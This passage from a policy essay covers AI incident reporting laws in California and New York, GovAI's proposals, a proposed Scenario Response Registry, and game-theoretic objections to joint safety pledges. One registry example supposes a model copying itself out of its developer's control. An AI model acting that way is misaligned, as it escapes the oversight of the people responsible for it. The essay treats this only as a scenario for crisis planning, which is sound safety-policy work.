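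The state laws also prioritise confidentiality, exempting reports in California and New York from public records requests. New York will publish anonymised, combined information once a year from January 2028, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. If a developer reports a faulty test environment in January 2027, its rivals might wait a year for a summary that doesn't mention the supplier. By contrast, Irregular's own warning in July 2026 reached its clients within days.

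Secrecy also limits the law's value as a focal point, because developers know they are all required to report but can't see whether the others do. In August the chair of the California assembly committee that oversees the law said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it, Mission Local reports. Publishing a yearly count of each company's reports, without details of the incidents, would give developers better grounds for expecting one another to comply, though it might embarrass the companies that report most honestly.

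GovAI recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases, and developers would have to preserve the relevant data, plan how to fix the failure and carry out the plan. Authorities would make sure the lessons reached the industry. The wider duties and independent investigations make it riskier for a company not to report. GovAI also suggests trying out safe harbours, which encourage reporting by protecting a company from some penalties if it reports early and candidly.

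The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary sharing of near misses, which conflicts with the first of these recommendations. Requiring only a short notice, with a full report if the authority asks for one, could address much of the Forum's concern that serious cases would be buried. The disclosures of summer 2026 suggest that a purely voluntary system would let each company's lawyers decide when to report.

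On 18 November California published recommendations to expand incident reporting and require independent safety testing throughout a model's development (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state has already passed laws on independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. On 17 November New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help regulators learn from one another, but developers would benefit only if the regulators then warned them.

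### Filing plans before a crisis

Reporting laws apply after something has gone wrong. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' safety policies focus on preventing disasters and don't cover how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. In a crisis, they would have to hold the most important conversations for the first time, without knowing how the others made decisions. No single company has enough reason to fix this, because it would pay for the preparations while everyone shared the benefits.

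Mengesha proposes a *Scenario Response Registry*, which would work in four steps:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a set of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself.
2. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan in a standard format. It sets out what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they would commit.
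3. A public authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests improvements.
4. The participants practise together, and the panel updates the scenarios after exercises and real incidents.

The full plans could stay confidential among the participants and the authority. Mengesha expects the plans to create common knowledge of how each participant would act. They could also reveal thresholds, which developers in a stalled chain can't see. If two developers each filed a plan to publish a certain kind of incident once two others did, and a third was already publishing, the authority could tell the two that they only needed to start together to meet both conditions.

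Developers have reasons to keep their plans vague. A precise plan limits what their managers can do later and shows regulators how far they can push. Mengesha therefore suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Participants could also post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. In the dilemma where hiding an incident gains a developer 2 and the authority catches one case in four, the bond would have to be worth at least 8 to remove the temptation.

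The main reason to file plans early is to reduce uncertainty. Mengesha cites experiments on climate change in which groups had to invest enough to avoid a catastrophe. When players didn't know exactly how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. A registry can make developers less uncertain about one another, though not about how close a catastrophe is.

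The plan has weaknesses, several of which Mengesha acknowledges. The panel could choose the wrong scenarios, companies could file plans they can't or don't intend to carry out, and everyone could become overconfident because the paperwork looked complete. Mengesha also considers a worldwide registry unrealistic for now, and suggests starting with one country, two countries or a group of developers that use compatible procedures. Mengesha gives no evidence that a registry would change what AI companies do in a real crisis. A trial with a few scenarios and regular exercises would be an inexpensive way to start testing whether it would.

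### Objections to joint pledges

In an assurance game, a joint pledge can be useful without a penalty, as long as the signers can see whether the others are keeping it. The common criticism that companies sign pledges for the publicity and then carry on as before is right in a prisoner's dilemma, where a pledge without audits, bonds or exclusion is unlikely to change much. Responsible Care is a good example of companies doing this, and the White House Accord had no deadlines for its first two months.

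A pledge that needs everyone's agreement may also end up as weak as its least willing signer wants. Suppose six developers are agreeing on a deadline for telling each other about incidents, and the shortest deadlines they would accept are 3, 7, 14, 14, 30 and 60 days. If all six have to sign, the deadline will be 60 days. If four are enough, it can be 14 days, although two developers will stay outside. The pledge can also require signers to report within 14 days and let the strictest developers promise to report sooner. However, if the two outsiders are the most likely to have a serious accident, a weaker pledge that includes them might be better.

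The most serious worry is that companies will use safety as an excuse to weaken competition. In 1980 makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed the annual meeting of an American fire safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipes out of its model safety code. Many local governments routinely adopted the code as law. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube* (1988) that the companies' efforts to influence the vote were not immune from competition law.

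Large AI developers could do something similar by writing reporting or audit rules that only they can afford to follow. Smaller developers and outside experts should therefore have votes on the rules, and a government observer should attend the meetings. Requirements can also grow with the capability of a developer's models, so that a small company with a weak model doesn't have to search hundreds of millions of transcripts. Limiting a pledge to safety failures makes it harder to misuse, because competitors can warn each other about a faulty test environment without agreeing on products or release dates.
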